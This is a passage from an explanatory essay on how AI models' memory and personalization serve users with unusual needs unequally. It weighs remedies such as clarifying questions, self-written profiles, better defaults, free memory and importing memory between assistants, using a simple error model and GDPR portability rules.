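A company can still reduce what users lose by choosing privacy. It could have the assistant ask for a relevant fact and not keep it after the conversation ends. Users would have to repeat themselves in later conversations, but they would get a good answer. The company could also stop tying separate choices together. For example, Gemini users who object only to Google training its models on their chats have to give up memory as well.

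Bergman and colleagues favour what the disability-justice writer Mia Mingus calls liberatory access, in which responsibility for access moves from the individual to the collective. Wang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their experiments, arguing that more settings won't solve the problem because managing them takes more attention than users can reasonably give. For memory, companies would have to find out whom their assistants serve badly, without waiting for those people to explain themselves.

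### Asking at the right moment

An assistant can ask a question when a good answer depends on who the user is. To decide whether to ask, it could consider how its answer would differ for different kinds of people. The capital of Peru is the same for everyone, but an exercise plan that suits other people may be dangerous for someone with a heart condition.

If a clear reply is worth four passing remarks, as in the simple model, one question would reduce the unusual user's error from 1.25 to 0.67, which is below the threshold of 1. Questions help most when the assistant remembers little about the user. A clear reply reduces the average error by 0.5 for a new user but by only 0.009 for someone who has already made 36 disclosures. If answering a question is as much of a nuisance as an extra error of 0.05, it is worth asking only people with fewer than 12 disclosures.

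In tests by Bose and colleagues, answers matched new users' preferences fairly well after only five questions, but the questions had to be well chosen. If a user cares about three of 25 possible preferences, five questions chosen at random will find only 0.6 of them on average.

The users in those tests were simulated, so they answered every question. A real person might answer five questions to get a marathon training plan, but probably not to get an idea for dinner. Newcomers would also have to answer more of the questions, since heavy users have often given the same information in passing. A question can also slightly harm a typical user, whose error in the model rises from 0 to 0.25 after one reply. No known study has tested whether questions narrow the gap between new and long-standing users of a real assistant.

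### Profiles that users write themselves

A short profile in the custom instructions promotes equal opportunity because anyone can write one on their first day. Sampson and Bogen distinguish personalization started by the user from personalization started by the company, which often uses inferences the user never sees. Users who write a profile know what they have provided, and they can mention a wheelchair without disclosing the illness that made it necessary.

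Writing a useful profile takes some skill. Wang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to write instructions about when a chatbot should personalize its answers. The most common request, from 264 people, was not to personalize answers for work, while 109 people wanted personalization only for work. Some instructions were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required". The instructions also didn't always match the choices people had made about individual questions.

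Stating facts about oneself is easier than writing rules like these, so the study probably overstates the difficulty. But users also have to recognize which facts are unusual. Someone who grew up with very hot food may consider it normal and not mention it. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) warns that sophisticated personalization may mainly benefit people who are good with technology, and an empty text box does little to prevent that.

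A list of headings would help people tell an assistant about themselves. 9to5Mac reproduces a prompt that people can use to move their stored information from one assistant to another. It covers their preferred tone and format; their name, job, family and interests; their projects and goals; the tools they use; and the corrections they have made. Someone with no history could fill in the same headings by hand in a few minutes.

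The assistant must then use the profile, and users can't easily check whether it does. In Wang and colleagues' study, 251 people had put their name in ChatGPT's custom instructions. When they asked ChatGPT whether it knew their name, 97 of them got the answer no. A model may use a fact in its replies even if it answers no when asked about it, so this doesn't prove that ChatGPT ignored those profiles. The model was also a small one from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

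### Better default answers

Better defaults are the only remedy that helps people who disclose nothing. Wang and colleagues suggest making default content less centred on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies, so that the majority shares the burden of a poor fit.

In the model, moving the default half a unit towards the unusual user reduces her error when she has disclosed nothing from 4 to 2.25, and raises the typical user's error from 0 to 0.25. But the error for someone equally unusual in the other direction rises from 4 to 6.25, and the population's average error rises from 1 to 1.25. This shift is justified mainly if the existing default is off-centre, or if the worst-served people mostly differ from it in the same way.

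Offering a range avoids much of this conflict. Suppose the assistant suggests three dishes, at −1.5, 0 and +1.5 on the scale, and the user picks the closest. The typical user's error stays at 0 and the unusual user's is 0.25. The average is about 0.21, as low as after 15 disclosures, without the assistant storing anything. This works for dinners and films, where people can recognize what suits them, but less well for medical advice, where they may not know which option is right, or for a letter to a landlord, where they need one good version.

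To find out what the range should include, developers could use design for the margins, an approach that Bergman and colleagues recommend. Developers start with the people who face the greatest risk and have the least protection, involve them from the first ideas onwards, and then combine what they learn with the needs of other users. For a dating app, they might begin with people in countries where their sexuality is a crime. This takes much longer than a survey, and Bergman and colleagues caution that consultation can be a token gesture that gives participants no power over the result.

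Guessing from a user's group would be quicker but risks stereotyping. Kirk and colleagues warn that assumptions based on where someone lives or which group they belong to may amount to categorizing people without their consent. When Wang and colleagues stated the user's race or gender in the prompt, GPT-4o mini recommended *Little Women* to all the women and none of the men, and *Black Panther* to all the Black users and 6% of the White ones. In real accounts, ChatGPT recommended *Black Panther* to only one of 400 people. A model that adapts to groups like this replaces one default with several. Knowledge about different groups is more useful for widening the range of options everyone gets.

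### Equal memory on free plans

Giving free users the same memory as subscribers would stop price from limiting how well an assistant knows them. It would help people with unusual tastes most. If an assistant used only four of a free user's disclosures but 36 of a subscriber's, the free plan would raise the error from 0.09 to 0.25 for someone with average taste. For someone whose taste is two units from average, it would raise the error from 0.13 to 1.25, an increase seven times as large.

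Google has partly done this. In March 2026 it made Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos and YouTube, free for all Gemini users in the United States, according to Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026).

However, free memory costs money to provide, and if advertisers pay for it, the company has more reason to exploit what users reveal. Free users would also still have weaker models, which use the same information less effectively. A cheaper first step would be to guarantee every user reliable memory for the few facts that matter most, such as allergies, disabilities and the language they read best, and to charge for extra capacity. Users would have to agree to have these facts stored, since some are sensitive.

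### Taking a memory to another assistant

Until recently, people who changed assistants had to start again. In March 2026, *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026) announced two ways to bring a history to Gemini. Users can paste a prompt from Gemini into their old assistant, which summarizes what it has stored about them, and then paste the summary into Gemini. They can also upload their old conversations. Google allows up to five files a day, of up to 5 GB each, and warns that the import may take a day (*Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps*).

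Anthropic offers the same kind of copying and pasting for Claude. Its *Import and export your memory from Claude* lists the import as available on free and paid plans and describes how to export memory from Claude.

Importing chats supports equal opportunity because users lose less when they switch assistants. It could also help people who can't pay. A free ChatGPT user whose older chats no longer affect the answers could export them all and upload them to Gemini, where the user can at least search and continue them for free.

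But importing memory does nothing for people without a history. Anthropic's *Switch to Claude without starting over* promises that "your first conversation feels like your hundredth", which can be true only for people who have already used another assistant. In the model, an unusual person who brings 36 disclosures to a new assistant starts with an error of 0.13, while an equally unusual person who brings none starts with an error of 4. Importing memory can therefore widen the gap between an assistant's new users.

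Importing memory from another assistant can also carry over mistakes. Gaertner observes that a system, rather than a person, assembled the summary in Google's demonstration from asides over months of chats. Under the prompt that 9to5Mac reproduces, the old assistant is supposed to keep the user's own words where possible and leave nothing out, but it may not comply. If a wrong note reaches the new assistant without the original conversation, it has nothing to check the note against. The import can also include notes about friends and relatives, and Google uses imported chats to train its models.

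Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a related right to obtain the personal data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format and pass it to another company. The right applies when the company processes the data automatically on the basis of consent or a contract. Under European regulators' guidance, it covers data that a company observes about someone's use of a service, but not what the company infers from that data. The right should therefore cover the messages a user typed into ChatGPT, but perhaps not the summary that background synthesis produced from them. The right doesn't oblige the new company to make good use of the data it receives.

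When Google introduced its import tools, it left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, so many people with a legal right to move their data couldn't use the tools. PPC Land's *Gemini brings memories and chat import to UK users* (2026) dates the British release to 29 April. The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe* describes a European release, but Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* covers only the United Kingdom, so it is unclear when users in the EU got the tools.

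Wang and colleagues call for users to be able to export their data, delete it and switch services without penalty. Deletion matters because importing a memory copies it, so two companies hold the same information about the user unless the user deletes the original.
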